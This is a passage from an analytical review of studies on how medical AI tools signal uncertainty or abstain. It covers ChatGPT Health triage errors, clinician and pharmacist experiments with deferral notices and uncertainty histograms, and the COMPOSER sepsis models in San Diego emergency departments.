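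In the headline result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%). All 64 responses came from only two scenarios. The system under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It did not under-triage in any of 128 responses to four more familiar emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). Pooling all six scenarios would give an under-triage rate of 17%. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general, but the asthma result is still a serious and repeatable failure.

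Missing data did not cause these errors. In the asthma scenario, the system's explanation identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but gave it little weight because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis scenario, all five errors occurred when the laboratory results were present. Extra findings helped most with patients who could safely stay at home, reducing the share for whom the system recommended too much care from 95% to 34%.

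Half of the scenarios had two acceptable levels, and the system chose an acceptable one in 96.0% of these responses. When both C and D were acceptable, it chose the less urgent C 72.7% of the time. In these borderline scenarios, the level also changed more often when a comment was added, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious (13.3% of responses, up from 3.3%). A model might be expected to express doubt in borderline cases, but the system had to answer with a single letter, which hid any doubt.

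Newer models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. Under-triage occurred in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. The questions were different, so these figures do not show that the asthma failure has been fixed.

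The suicide scenarios in the Mount Sinai test involved a safety rule, which interrupts a system's normal answer because of what the patient has said, however sure the model is. More information may resolve the uncertainty that makes a model abstain, but a normal test result should not switch off a safety rule. ChatGPT Health's rule is to show a banner linking to a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide.

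Triage software should distinguish messages about missing data from warnings that a patient may need immediate help. A "temperature missing" message can disappear once a nurse enters the temperature, but a warning about suicidal thoughts should stay until a clinician has assessed the patient. If both appear as "unable to give a recommendation", staff cannot tell whether the patient needs another measurement or immediate help.

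## Experiments in which clinicians see uncertainty alerts

None of the tests described so far showed an alert to someone making a decision. Simulations of abstention typically assume that when software withholds a prediction and displays a notice, clinicians decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 US clinicians and found that it does not fully hold, because clinicians missed more treatments when they saw the notice than when they had no AI.

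### "The model defers to you"

The study used written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of them, or none. Clinicians rated how likely each condition was and decided whether to give the standard treatment for it: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record, and their average rating determined the correct diagnosis.

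Most participants were hospital physicians, and about a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each saw nine cases, the first three without AI. In the other six, a model scored each condition from 0 to 100. Three of these six cases included at least one condition that the model usually got wrong. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw the model's scores for those conditions. For the other 134, the software replaced those scores with the message "the model defers to you" and still displayed the scores for the remaining conditions. Before continuing, these 134 clinicians had to confirm that a deferral meant the software "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

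Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the software abstained more accurately than it probably could with a real uncertainty estimate. The model was right on about 10% of the 28 withheld predictions and 91% of the 107 that everyone in the AI groups could see. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians react to the notice when the software withholds nearly the right set of predictions.

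### Fewer unneeded treatments, but just as many missed ones

The table covers only the conditions with unreliable predictions.

| Measure | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

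Before collecting data, Jabbour and colleagues registered diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome and expected bad predictions to lower it but abstention not to. Abstention worked by that measure, but treatment accuracy recovered only partly. The remaining gap, 55% versus 62%, was not statistically significant.

Abstention prevented nearly all the extra unneeded treatments that bad predictions caused, but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when the software abstained, about the same as when it showed a prediction that was usually wrong.

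An earlier version of the paper, *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), reported that announced abstention increased missed treatments by 35% and missed diagnoses by 18% in relative terms, compared with no AI. The absolute increases were 11 percentage points for missed treatments and 7 points for missed diagnoses (from 39% to 46%). Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant in the later version. Accuracies in the earlier version were slightly different (66% without AI, 56% with wrong advice and 64% with abstention), but the pattern was the same.

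The software may still have been useful overall. For the conditions with reliable predictions, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the abstention group. Weighting both sets of conditions by their share of the 135 predictions gives an overall treatment accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention.

However, the total number of missed treatments could have gone up. In the abstention group, missed treatments fell from 15% to 11% where the prediction was visible and rose from 31% to 42% where it was withheld. The fall could be due to chance. On these figures, abstention would cause more missed treatments than it prevented if more than about 27% of the needed treatments were for conditions with withheld predictions.

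### Did clinicians read the notice as "nothing wrong"?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the notice to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. If so, they should have given fewer treatments, which would increase missed treatments and reduce unneeded ones. The change from no AI to announced abstention in each group shows whether the results fit this pattern.

| Group | Change in missed treatments | Change in unneeded treatments |
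|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | +11 points | +1 point |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners | +10 points | −8 points |
| Physicians | +11 points | +3 points |
| Had used decision support before | +2 points | −9 points |
| Had not used it before | +13 points | +4 points |

The results for physician assistants and nurse practitioners most clearly fit the explanation that abstention made clinicians more reluctant to treat. Physicians missed more treatments without giving fewer unneeded ones, so they seem to have become worse at telling which patients needed treatment, not just more reluctant to treat. But the estimates are very uncertain. For all clinicians combined, the 95% confidence interval for unneeded treatments under abstention runs from 19% to 68%, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the differences between groups for statistical significance. The diagnostic results fit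 the explanation slightly better than the treatment results do, because false positives were a little lower with abstention than without AI.

The difficulty ratings are evidence against the idea that the abstention notice reassured clinicians. A reassuring notice should have made the cases seem easier, but clinicians rated their difficulty 1.27 on average with abstention and 1.17 without AI, on a scale from 1 to 4. The knowledge check also makes it less likely that clinicians simply misunderstood the notice, although someone can answer correctly at the start and still react differently to the notice several cases later.

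Jabbour and colleagues suggest another explanation, availability bias, which is the tendency to judge something as more likely if it comes to mind easily. Suppose the screen shows a score of 90 for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia. The clinician may settle on heart failure because its score is visible, and think less about pneumonia. In that case, the predictions that remain on the screen cause the missed treatments.

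The experiment can't separate these explanations, because clinicians in the abstention group saw both the notice and the scores for other conditions, while the comparison cases had neither. A group that saw the same scores but a blank in place of the notice would help show which mattered. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors.

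Experience may reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among the 78 clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 points among the 181 who had not. But experience with any "clinical decision support tool" counted, even one without AI, and the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians. It is therefore too early to conclude that training solves the problem.

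### When the notice improved accuracy

Telling people that a model had abstained worked better in an earlier experiment on a much simpler task. For *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) recruited 198 people online and asked them whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images that a model had deferred to humans. The researchers split the images evenly among four displays, and the model's prediction was right for half of the images.

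| What the person saw with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56% |
| Both the notice and the prediction | About 59% |

(The last two figures are calculated from the averages in the paper.) Bondi and colleagues think the notice helped because people concentrated harder after inferring that the image was difficult. They did not measure how long people spent on each image, so this is only a plausible guess.

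The predictions reduced accuracy even though half of them were right. When shown without a notice, right predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 points and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7. Right predictions often matched what people already thought, whereas wrong ones came on images they were unsure about. Without predictions, people were correct on 66.3% of the images that the model classified correctly and on 50.5% (about chance) of those it got wrong. People also moved towards the model's answer more often when they had little confidence in their own.

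Triage could have the same problem if a patient who confuses the model also confuses the nurse. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time on the balanced set of images used to tune the deferral system, but participants were right only 58.4% of the time on the deferred images when they saw no message. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had deliberately included many images that the model got wrong, so the gap is exaggerated. It still illustrates why the reviewer's error rate in the earlier cost calculation has to be measured on flagged cases.

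The benefit of the notice is consistent with the harm that Jabbour and colleagues found. Bondi and colleagues asked one question about each image, so no other prediction on the screen could distract people from the answer the model had withheld. They also report overall accuracy, which combines missed animals with false sightings. If Jabbour and colleagues had reported only diagnostic accuracy, their notice would also have looked almost harmless.

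### Pharmacists and a graph of uncertainty

Instead of hiding an unreliable prediction, a system can display it with an indication of its uncertainty. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 30 US pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photograph, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each made 100 checks without AI and 100 with it.

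All the pharmacists with AI help saw ticks or crosses showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. For 15 of them, the software added a histogram of 50 probabilities produced by the dropout sampling described earlier. A single green peak meant the 50 predictions agreed, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant they did not. Pharmacists had asked to see these probabilities when the team was designing the tool.

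The model normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images on which it was right only 79% of the time. The pharmacists were right in 91.3% of checks without AI, 93.1% with the histogram and 94.2% with the ticks and crosses alone. Showing the uncertainty therefore led to slightly lower accuracy overall than leaving it out, but the result depends heavily on the type of case.

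| Pills and AI advice | Checks per pharmacist with AI | Correct without AI | Correct without histogram | Correct with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pills, advice to accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, advice to reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pills, advice to reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, advice to accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

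The histogram helped in three of the four situations. In the fourth, which made up 60 of the 100 checks, the pills were right and the software recommended accepting them. Pharmacists with the histogram rejected 5.9% of these bottles, compared with 0.8% in the other group. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more cautious. They consider the extra checking worthwhile because rechecking a correct bottle is better than giving a patient the wrong medicine.

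The histogram's value depends on how often the pills are wrong. If 1% of 10,000 bottles were wrong and the software gave the right advice 98.46% of the time, pharmacists who behaved as they did in the trial would wrongly reject about 490 more bottles with the histogram than without it, and catch about four more wrong ones. That is more than 100 extra needless rejections for each additional error caught. Pharmacists who rarely saw a wrong bottle would probably behave differently, so these numbers are only a guide to how quickly small changes in caution can add up.

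The most important safety result comes from only two checks per pharmacist, or 30 decisions in each group, in which the software approved the wrong pills. One group made 25 correct decisions (83.3%) and the other made 23 (76.7%), a difference too small to show that the histogram protects against a wrong approval. There is more evidence for checks in which the software correctly recommended rejection, where each group made 330 decisions and the difference was about 14 correct decisions.

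Comparisons with unaided work are also less reliable than they look, because the 100 unaided checks used different images from the AI-assisted ones. Both groups saw the same images when they had AI help.

### Faster decisions, longer looks and more trust

An alert that improved decisions but slowed them down could be hard to use in a crowded department. In the pharmacist trial, the group that saw the histogram was about 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster per check than the group without it, depending on the situation. It was also faster than unaided pharmacists, except when the software wrongly recommended rejecting the right pills. But the histogram group was younger on average (36 versus 43), and fewer of its members had worked for more than 20 years. With only 15 people in each group, these differences could account for part of the gap in speed.

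In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Lester and colleagues (2025) used the participants' webcams to track where they looked. Pharmacists looked at the filled pills for a median of 0.92 seconds when they saw the histogram, compared with 0.80 seconds both when they had no AI help and when they saw only the ticks and crosses. This suggests that they didn't simply use the histogram as a substitute for checking the pills.

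The pharmacists did, however, check in a different order. Without AI, they looked at the filled pills last in 66.4% of checks. With the histogram, they did so in 24.4% of checks, and looked at the histogram itself last in 50.6%. They may have used the histogram to decide whether they had checked enough. If so, a histogram with a single peak for a wrong prediction could stop them from looking again.

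It's unclear how pharmacists could decide faster when they looked at the pills for longer. They might have saved time elsewhere, but the two analyses also used somewhat different data. The reaction-time analysis used average times for whole decisions. The eye-tracking analysis used median times for parts of the screen and excluded outliers. It kept 2,449 of the 3,000 unaided checks. The journal also warns that the trial was registered retrospectively, so the registration cannot rule out later changes to the outcome measures.

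In the main paper, the team favours showing uncertainty because doing so made pharmacists more likely to catch wrong pills. In the eye-tracking paper, the team favours the simpler display because the histogram may overload people. Both conclusions are reasonable, since extra attention helps when something is wrong but is otherwise a burden.

Pharmacists also rated their trust in the advice from 0 to 100 after each aided check. In the main paper, Lester and colleagues summarise a separate analysis in which the histogram significantly increased trust. But pharmacists who saw the histogram also rejected the software's correct approvals more often. People can apparently trust a system more because it shows its uncertainty and still follow its advice less. A hospital that asked nurses only whether they trusted an alert would therefore learn little about how it affected their decisions.

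### How abstention changes the response to other advice

Software that sometimes abstains may also change how people treat the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered online experiment on personal finance. Participants made a series of decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained, and they never learned whether they or the adviser had been right.

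Abstention made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more likely to accept the remaining advice, but it tended to have the opposite effect on those who considered themselves less knowledgeable. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Confident people have to compare every recommendation with their own judgement, so fewer recommendations give them some relief. When the adviser abstains, less confident people have to decide alone and also wonder why it gave no recommendation.

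The adviser abstained at random, and its advice was always appropriate in both groups, so better advice can't explain why confident people accepted more of it. Accepting more advice was probably useful in this experiment, and exploratory results suggest that it made confident users more accurate. In triage, it could be harmful if an experienced nurse became more willing to accept a wrong prediction because the software had abstained on other patients. But financial choices made online are very different from triage, and the "experts" in this study were people who rated themselves highly, not professionals.

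### Comparing the formats

The experiments used different tasks, so their effect sizes can't be ranked against each other. Comparisons within each experiment are more informative.

| Format | Compared with | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph beside the advice (pharmacists) | Advice without the graph | Caught more wrong pills | Rejected more right pills when the advice was to accept |
| Notice beside the prediction (animal images) | Prediction without a notice | Accuracy about 59%, up from 56% | Accuracy about 3 points lower than with the notice alone |
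| Notice, only answer withheld (animal images) | No message | Accuracy 61.9%, up from 58.4% | None reported; error types not separated |
| Notice, one of several answers withheld (clinicians) | Unreliable prediction shown | Fewer unneeded treatments | No reduction in missed treatments |

The table omits plain statements of confidence, such as "60% sure", because none of these experiments compared them with another format. Jabbour and colleagues showed both AI groups scores that expressed how likely a disease was. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people without a background in statistics may find categories such as "deferred" easier to interpret than probabilities, but their experiment did not compare the two.

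The animal experiment tests the softer form of abstention that Kompa and colleagues favour, in which staff can still see a flagged prediction. The notice seems to have reduced the harm of wrong predictions. On images the model got wrong, people's accuracy was 41.9% with the prediction alone and averaged 50.6% across the other three displays. Even so, overall accuracy was higher when the prediction was hidden. That result applies to predictions that were no better than a coin toss. If a model's uncertain predictions were still right 80% of the time, hiding them would remove much more useful information.

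These experiments also did not test notices shown only after a nurse enters a triage level that differs from the model's. Lester and colleagues cite work by Fogliato and colleagues in which veterinary radiologists agreed with AI advice less often when it came after their own initial decision, whether or not the advice was correct. Notifying a nurse only after she has chosen a level may therefore protect her independent judgement but also make her less willing to correct a mistake.

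### How far the results carry over to triage

Jabbour and colleagues' experiment provides the closest evidence, because trained clinicians made decisions about real patients' records and the researchers counted missed treatments separately. The same arrangement could occur in triage. Suppose a tool with several outputs, like the one Levin and colleagues describe, gave the invented 74-year-old a low probability of surgery and a moderate probability of admission, but deferred on critical illness. The nurse might base the triage level on the two visible numbers and give too little thought to critical illness, which is the most important outcome for this patient. Withholding the whole recommendation would avoid that risk but would also remove two predictions that may be sound.

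Other features of the experiments make the size of any effect at triage hard to predict. Clinicians in the abstention group took a median of 20 minutes to complete nine cases and the questions that followed, and they had no patients waiting. Half of their cases with AI contained an unreliable prediction, so they saw the notice often. Hospital staff might examine a rare notice closely but ignore a frequent one. Real software would also withhold many correct predictions, which would remove some of the benefit clinicians got from the visible scores.

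More fundamentally, the participants could not collect new information. The clinicians had only the written cases and the pharmacists only the photographs. A triage nurse who sees "Pulse readings disagree" can count the pulse again, and prompting such checks may be the main way an uncertainty alert helps. The experiments measured how people interpret a doubtful prediction, so they provide almost no evidence about alerts that prompt staff to take a missing temperature or repeat an oxygen reading.

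The direction of the errors may depend on what people can do when they are unsure. Pharmacists could reject the bottle, which in practice usually means checking it again, and they did this more often when they saw the histogram. Clinicians in the respiratory study had to treat or not treat, and with abstention they left more conditions untreated. A nurse choosing between level 2 and level 3 has no neutral option either, unless the department lets her repeat the measurements or get a senior opinion before assigning the final level.

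## Sepsis and triage systems in use in emergency departments

COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can abstain, went live in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego in December 2022. Over the next five months, fewer patients with sepsis died there than its developers would have expected without it. This is weaker evidence that abstention saves lives than it may appear, because nurses saw only COMPOSER's risk alerts and probably never learned when it had abstained.

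In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. COMPOSER estimates every hour whether sepsis is about to begin. It makes its first prediction two hours into the visit, so it does not set the triage level. However, it has to work with the same kinds of missing and doubtful data as triage systems do.

### How COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate"

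*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-module sepsis prediction model built from 40 routine variables, mostly vital signs and laboratory results.

The first module gives each measurement a weight that depends on its age:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a number that the model learns separately for each variable. A new measurement has a weight of 1. Training starts with α at 1, which gives a weight of 0.88 after six hours and 0.54 after a day. Because the software has already rescaled every variable to have an average of zero, a lower weight moves an old reading towards the average. A small network then condenses the weighted values into 40 numbers that represent the patient at that hour.

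The second module runs the conformal test for unfamiliar patients mentioned earlier. It compares the 40 numbers with two collections of past cases, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each collection, it calculates the share of cases that are at least as unusual as the new one. If 30 of 1,000 cases are at least as unusual, the share is 3%. COMPOSER makes a prediction only if the share is above 5% for at least one collection. Otherwise it labels that hour "indeterminate."

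The third module is a network that turns the 40 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

Across more than 6 million hours of data from intensive care units and emergency departments, COMPOSER rejected about 20% of hours as indeterminate in patients without sepsis and about 8% in patients with it. In emergency departments alone, it rejected 13.6–16.1% of hours in patients without sepsis and 6.5–9.9% in those with it. A 5% cut-off would normally reject about 5% of ordinary cases or fewer. The rates were probably higher because of two choices by Shashikumar and colleagues. They selected the cases in COMPOSER's collections by how much data was missing and how wrong the model's prediction was, rather than at random, and they chose the limits that worked best when missing a case of sepsis counted as worse than a false alarm. These choices also help explain why COMPOSER rejected fewer hours in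 patients with sepsis. In the typical test group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had all of their septic hours rejected.

The software hides some faults before the test runs. If a variable has several readings in the same hour, the software uses the median. For the invented 74-year-old, whose monitor shows a pulse of 46 while the nurse counts 92, the median is 69, which is normal but matches neither reading. If nobody has taken her temperature, the software fills in the average. COMPOSER might still classify her record as unusual, but it could not report that the two pulse readings disagreed. To detect that, a hospital would need a separate data check that runs before the software combines the readings.

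The "indeterminate" label doesn't show whether the cause is a typing error, a missing test or a rare kind of patient. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, so that a message could include a specific recommendation, such as ordering more blood tests.

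### Fewer false alarms with the same positive predictive value

Shashikumar and colleagues trained COMPOSER on records from San Diego and tested it on records from Emory University Hospital, which is in another health system. COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network in the emergency department and 85.5% fewer in intensive care. However, the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, barely changed. This is odd, because removing about four-fifths of the false alarms should greatly increase that share unless most of the true alarms disappeared too.

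The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published rates, the number of hours in each dataset and the number of patients with sepsis.

| Emory records | Emergency, ordinary network | Emergency, COMPOSER | Intensive care, ordinary network | Intensive care, COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.172 | 0.038 | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.0% | 13.4% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
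| False alarms | 406,000 | 90,000 | 558,000 | 81,000 |
| True alarms | 61,000 | 14,000 | 167,000 | 26,000 |
| True alarms per patient with sepsis | 4.2 | 1.0 | 21 | 3.3 |

True alarms fell by more than three-quarters because COMPOSER gave fewer repeated alarms for the same patient. It still gave at least one correct alarm for about 90% of emergency patients with sepsis.

The likely reason is the rule Shashikumar and colleagues used to silence the model for six hours after each alarm. They counted an alarm as true if it came no more than 48 hours before sepsis began, so a patient could have about eight true alarms at most. The ordinary network's figures imply 21 true alarms per patient in intensive care, so its alarms cannot have followed the same rule if the published figures are right. Repeated alarms would have inflated both its false alarms and its positive predictive value.

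Specificity is a fairer comparison if it counts hours in the same way for both models. In the emergency department, the share of non-septic hours with a false positive fell from 17.9% to 5.3% with COMPOSER, a 70% reduction. With COMPOSER's sensitivity of 70.5% and sepsis in 2.7% of hours, the usual formula gives a positive predictive value of about 27% for COMPOSER and 10% for an equally sensitive network with the lower specificity. COMPOSER therefore probably reduced false alarms a little less than reported and improved positive predictive value much more than reported.

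It is unclear how much of this improvement came from abstention, because the ordinary network also lacked the weighting by age. In intensive care, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms than the commercial sepsis model then in use in San Diego, but in the emergency department the rates were almost the same (0.047 per patient-hour for COMPOSER, compared with 0.050). The commercial model had a higher positive predictive value in the emergency department, at 35.9% versus 20.8%. COMPOSER ranked patients there better and warned earlier, typically an hour before clinicians suspected an infection, compared with a few minutes for the commercial model.

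### Deaths before and after the launch

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes before and after the San Diego launch. It included 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 23 months before the launch and 1,152 from the five months after. After the launch, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model of the earlier trend. The estimated effect was therefore a fall of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths than predicted.

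More than half of the estimated effect comes from that prediction. Mortality was 10.3% before the launch and fell by only 0.8 percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce in groups of this size. The model predicted that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%, after adjusting for season, number of visits, patients' ages and illnesses, and Covid-19. Such a rise is plausible, since the five months ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But if the prediction was one percentage point too high, the benefit was less than half the estimate.

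The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves mainly as a safety net for poorer patients. Treatment improved at both, with 53.4% of patients receiving the full recommended set of tests, fluids and antibiotics, compared with an expected 48.4%.

The number of alerts also makes it unlikely that the alerts alone saved 22 lives. Nurses received 235 a month, or about 1,120 over the period. If 20.1% were correct, as in the earlier tests, about 225 of the 1,152 patients with sepsis had a correct alert. At the expected death rate, about 26 of them would have died, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to save 22 lives. More probably, the alerts were correct more often than in the tests, they identified patients who were sicker than average, the programme also helped patients without an alert, or chance explains part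 of the fall in deaths.

In the six months before launching COMPOSER, the hospitals surveyed nurses about their needs, held teaching sessions and had physicians review the system's output while it ran silently. The team adjusted both the algorithm and the alert in response. After the launch, nurses received regular feedback and could message a physician directly from the alert. Boussina and colleagues think the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. A commentary, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, attributes the result to the way the hospitals built COMPOSER into daily work.

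Boussina and colleagues could not isolate the effect of abstention because they did not compare COMPOSER with a version that made a prediction for every patient. They also had no comparison department without COMPOSER during the same months, and they did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

The systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies measured what happened to real patients or their treatment. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. This supports using risk alerts, but the trial compared an alert with usual care, so it does not show whether alerts should also express uncertainty.

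### What the nurses saw

COMPOSER wrote its score and the main reasons for it into the patient's record every hour. A nurse who opened the chart saw an alert only if the score was above a threshold. The nurse could reply that they suspected no infection, that treatment or tests were already in progress, or that they would notify a physician immediately. The alert stayed off for 8 hours after "no infection suspected" and for 12 hours after either of the other replies.

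As Boussina and colleagues describe it, this workflow did not display the "indeterminate" label. An indeterminate hour had no valid score, so it could not trigger an alert. To the nurse, it would have looked the same as an hour in which COMPOSER confidently classified the patient as well. The hospital result therefore applies to silent abstention combined with risk alerts, not to uncertainty alerts.

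That silence avoids the harm that an explicit notice caused clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, but the older danger of automation bias remains. In their 2021 paper, Shashikumar and colleagues argued that labelling low-quality data as indeterminate could protect staff from false confidence in a low score. The label can do this only if someone sees it. They also proposed using weekly or monthly rates of indeterminate cases to decide when the model needed changes, which doesn't require showing nurses the label. The San Diego team had a dashboard that tracked whether the typical value of each input was drifting out of range. It could reveal a faulty data feed, but not a mistyped blood pressure in one patient.

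Staff responded to most of the alerts they saw, choosing "will notify MD immediately" for about 55% and leaving only 5.9% without a reply. In Boussina and colleagues' example of an 80-year-old man, the predicted time from triage to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify a physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The reply may not have caused this difference. Even patients for whom nurses replied "no infection suspected" received antibiotics about 13 hours sooner than those whose alerts went unanswered, a difference just short of statistical significance. That reply is unlikely to speed up antibiotics, so nurses probably answered when they were already watching the patient closely.

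### Sending uncertain scores to a language model

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a newer version of COMPOSER that collects more information when the risk score is uncertain. The system sends an alert if the score is above 0.75, as before, and sends none if it is below 0.5. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, a language model reads the clinical notes before the system decides whether to alert.

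The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, looks for about 50 signs and symptoms, such as fever, chest pain or a positive blood culture. It checks for each one three times and the system takes the majority answer. A separate calculation then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it, including heart failure, blood clots in the lungs and heat stroke. For each condition D and the signs found, it uses Bayes' rule:

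P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(sign 1 | D) × P(sign 2 | D) × … / P(signs)

The system alerts if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and the language model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

The multiplication treats the signs as independent once the condition is known, but fever and raised inflammatory markers often occur together, so the formula can count much the same evidence twice. Shashikumar and colleagues also adjusted the probabilities to improve the system's performance on past cases, so they are not ordinary medical frequencies. An earlier version gives low blood pressure a probability of 0.05 in sepsis, although it is a classic sign of severe disease. The result can be useful for ranking conditions, but a nurse should not read it as the patient's chance of having sepsis.

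The hospitals ran the system silently on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024. Every patient had at least one score above 0.5, so the group was at higher risk than emergency patients in general.

| Version | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| With notes, looking only for signs of sepsis | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
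| With notes, comparing 19 conditions | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

The results on older records were similar, with the positive predictive value rising from 22.6% to 52.9%. But the best version's scoring rule was generous. An alert counted as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five for a patient with sepsis, but counted as false only if severe sepsis was ranked first for a patient without it. In use, a patient without sepsis could trigger an alert with severe sepsis ranked fourth, which this rule would not count as false.

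The size of this effect depends on the number of such alerts. The published rates imply 98 true alerts and about 71 false ones in the silent test. If severe sepsis was ranked second to fifth for another 71 patients without sepsis, the positive predictive value would drop from 58% to 41%. The version that checked only for signs of sepsis did not rank conditions, so this problem does not affect its 36.3%.

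Two physicians on the research team also reviewed the records of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues take this to mean that most of the false alarms were still useful. They may be right, but the physicians knew that the system had given an alert, and they were asked to look for suspected rather than proven infection. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the system gives an alert only if an infection is suspected, so many of the false alarms would be expected to involve one.

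Language models can also introduce errors when they read the notes. In *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, Shashikumar and Nemati print two models' answers about one patient. Mixtral quoted normal readings for blood pressure and pulse, but then cited "hypotension and tachycardia" as part of its evidence for organ dysfunction. The smaller model, Llama-3 8B, found no organ dysfunction but cited worsening kidney function as a reason to suspect infection. Over all patients, the two performed almost equally well. Taking the majority of three answers should remove some random errors, but it won't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

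The invented patient shows another limit. Her record has no temperature, but the note "warm to touch" suggests a fever. The language model could find this, but it reads her notes only if her score is between 0.5 and 0.75. If the software fills in an average temperature and her score comes out at 0.4, the missing temperature has kept the model from reading the note that suggests a fever. A completeness check would find the missing temperature whatever her score.

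Nurses still don't learn that the system was uncertain. If the score is 0.7 and the notes don't support sepsis, no alert appears. For patients in the uncertain range, the system may also have to wait until a clinician has written some notes. In the silent test it used unfinished notes, which shortens the wait but gives the language model less information.

### Clinicians' replies to the newer version

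A conference abstract, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), compares COMPOSER alone, used from December 2022 to July 2024, with COMPOSER-LLM, used from August 2024 to March 2025. Clinicians replied "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alerts with COMPOSER-LLM, down from 25–30% with COMPOSER alone and significantly lower than expected from the earlier trend. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but this difference was not statistically significant.

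The lower share suggests that clinicians found the newer alerts more believable. It doesn't show that the alerts were more often right, because a clinician who suspects no infection can be mistaken. The abstract contains no death rates.

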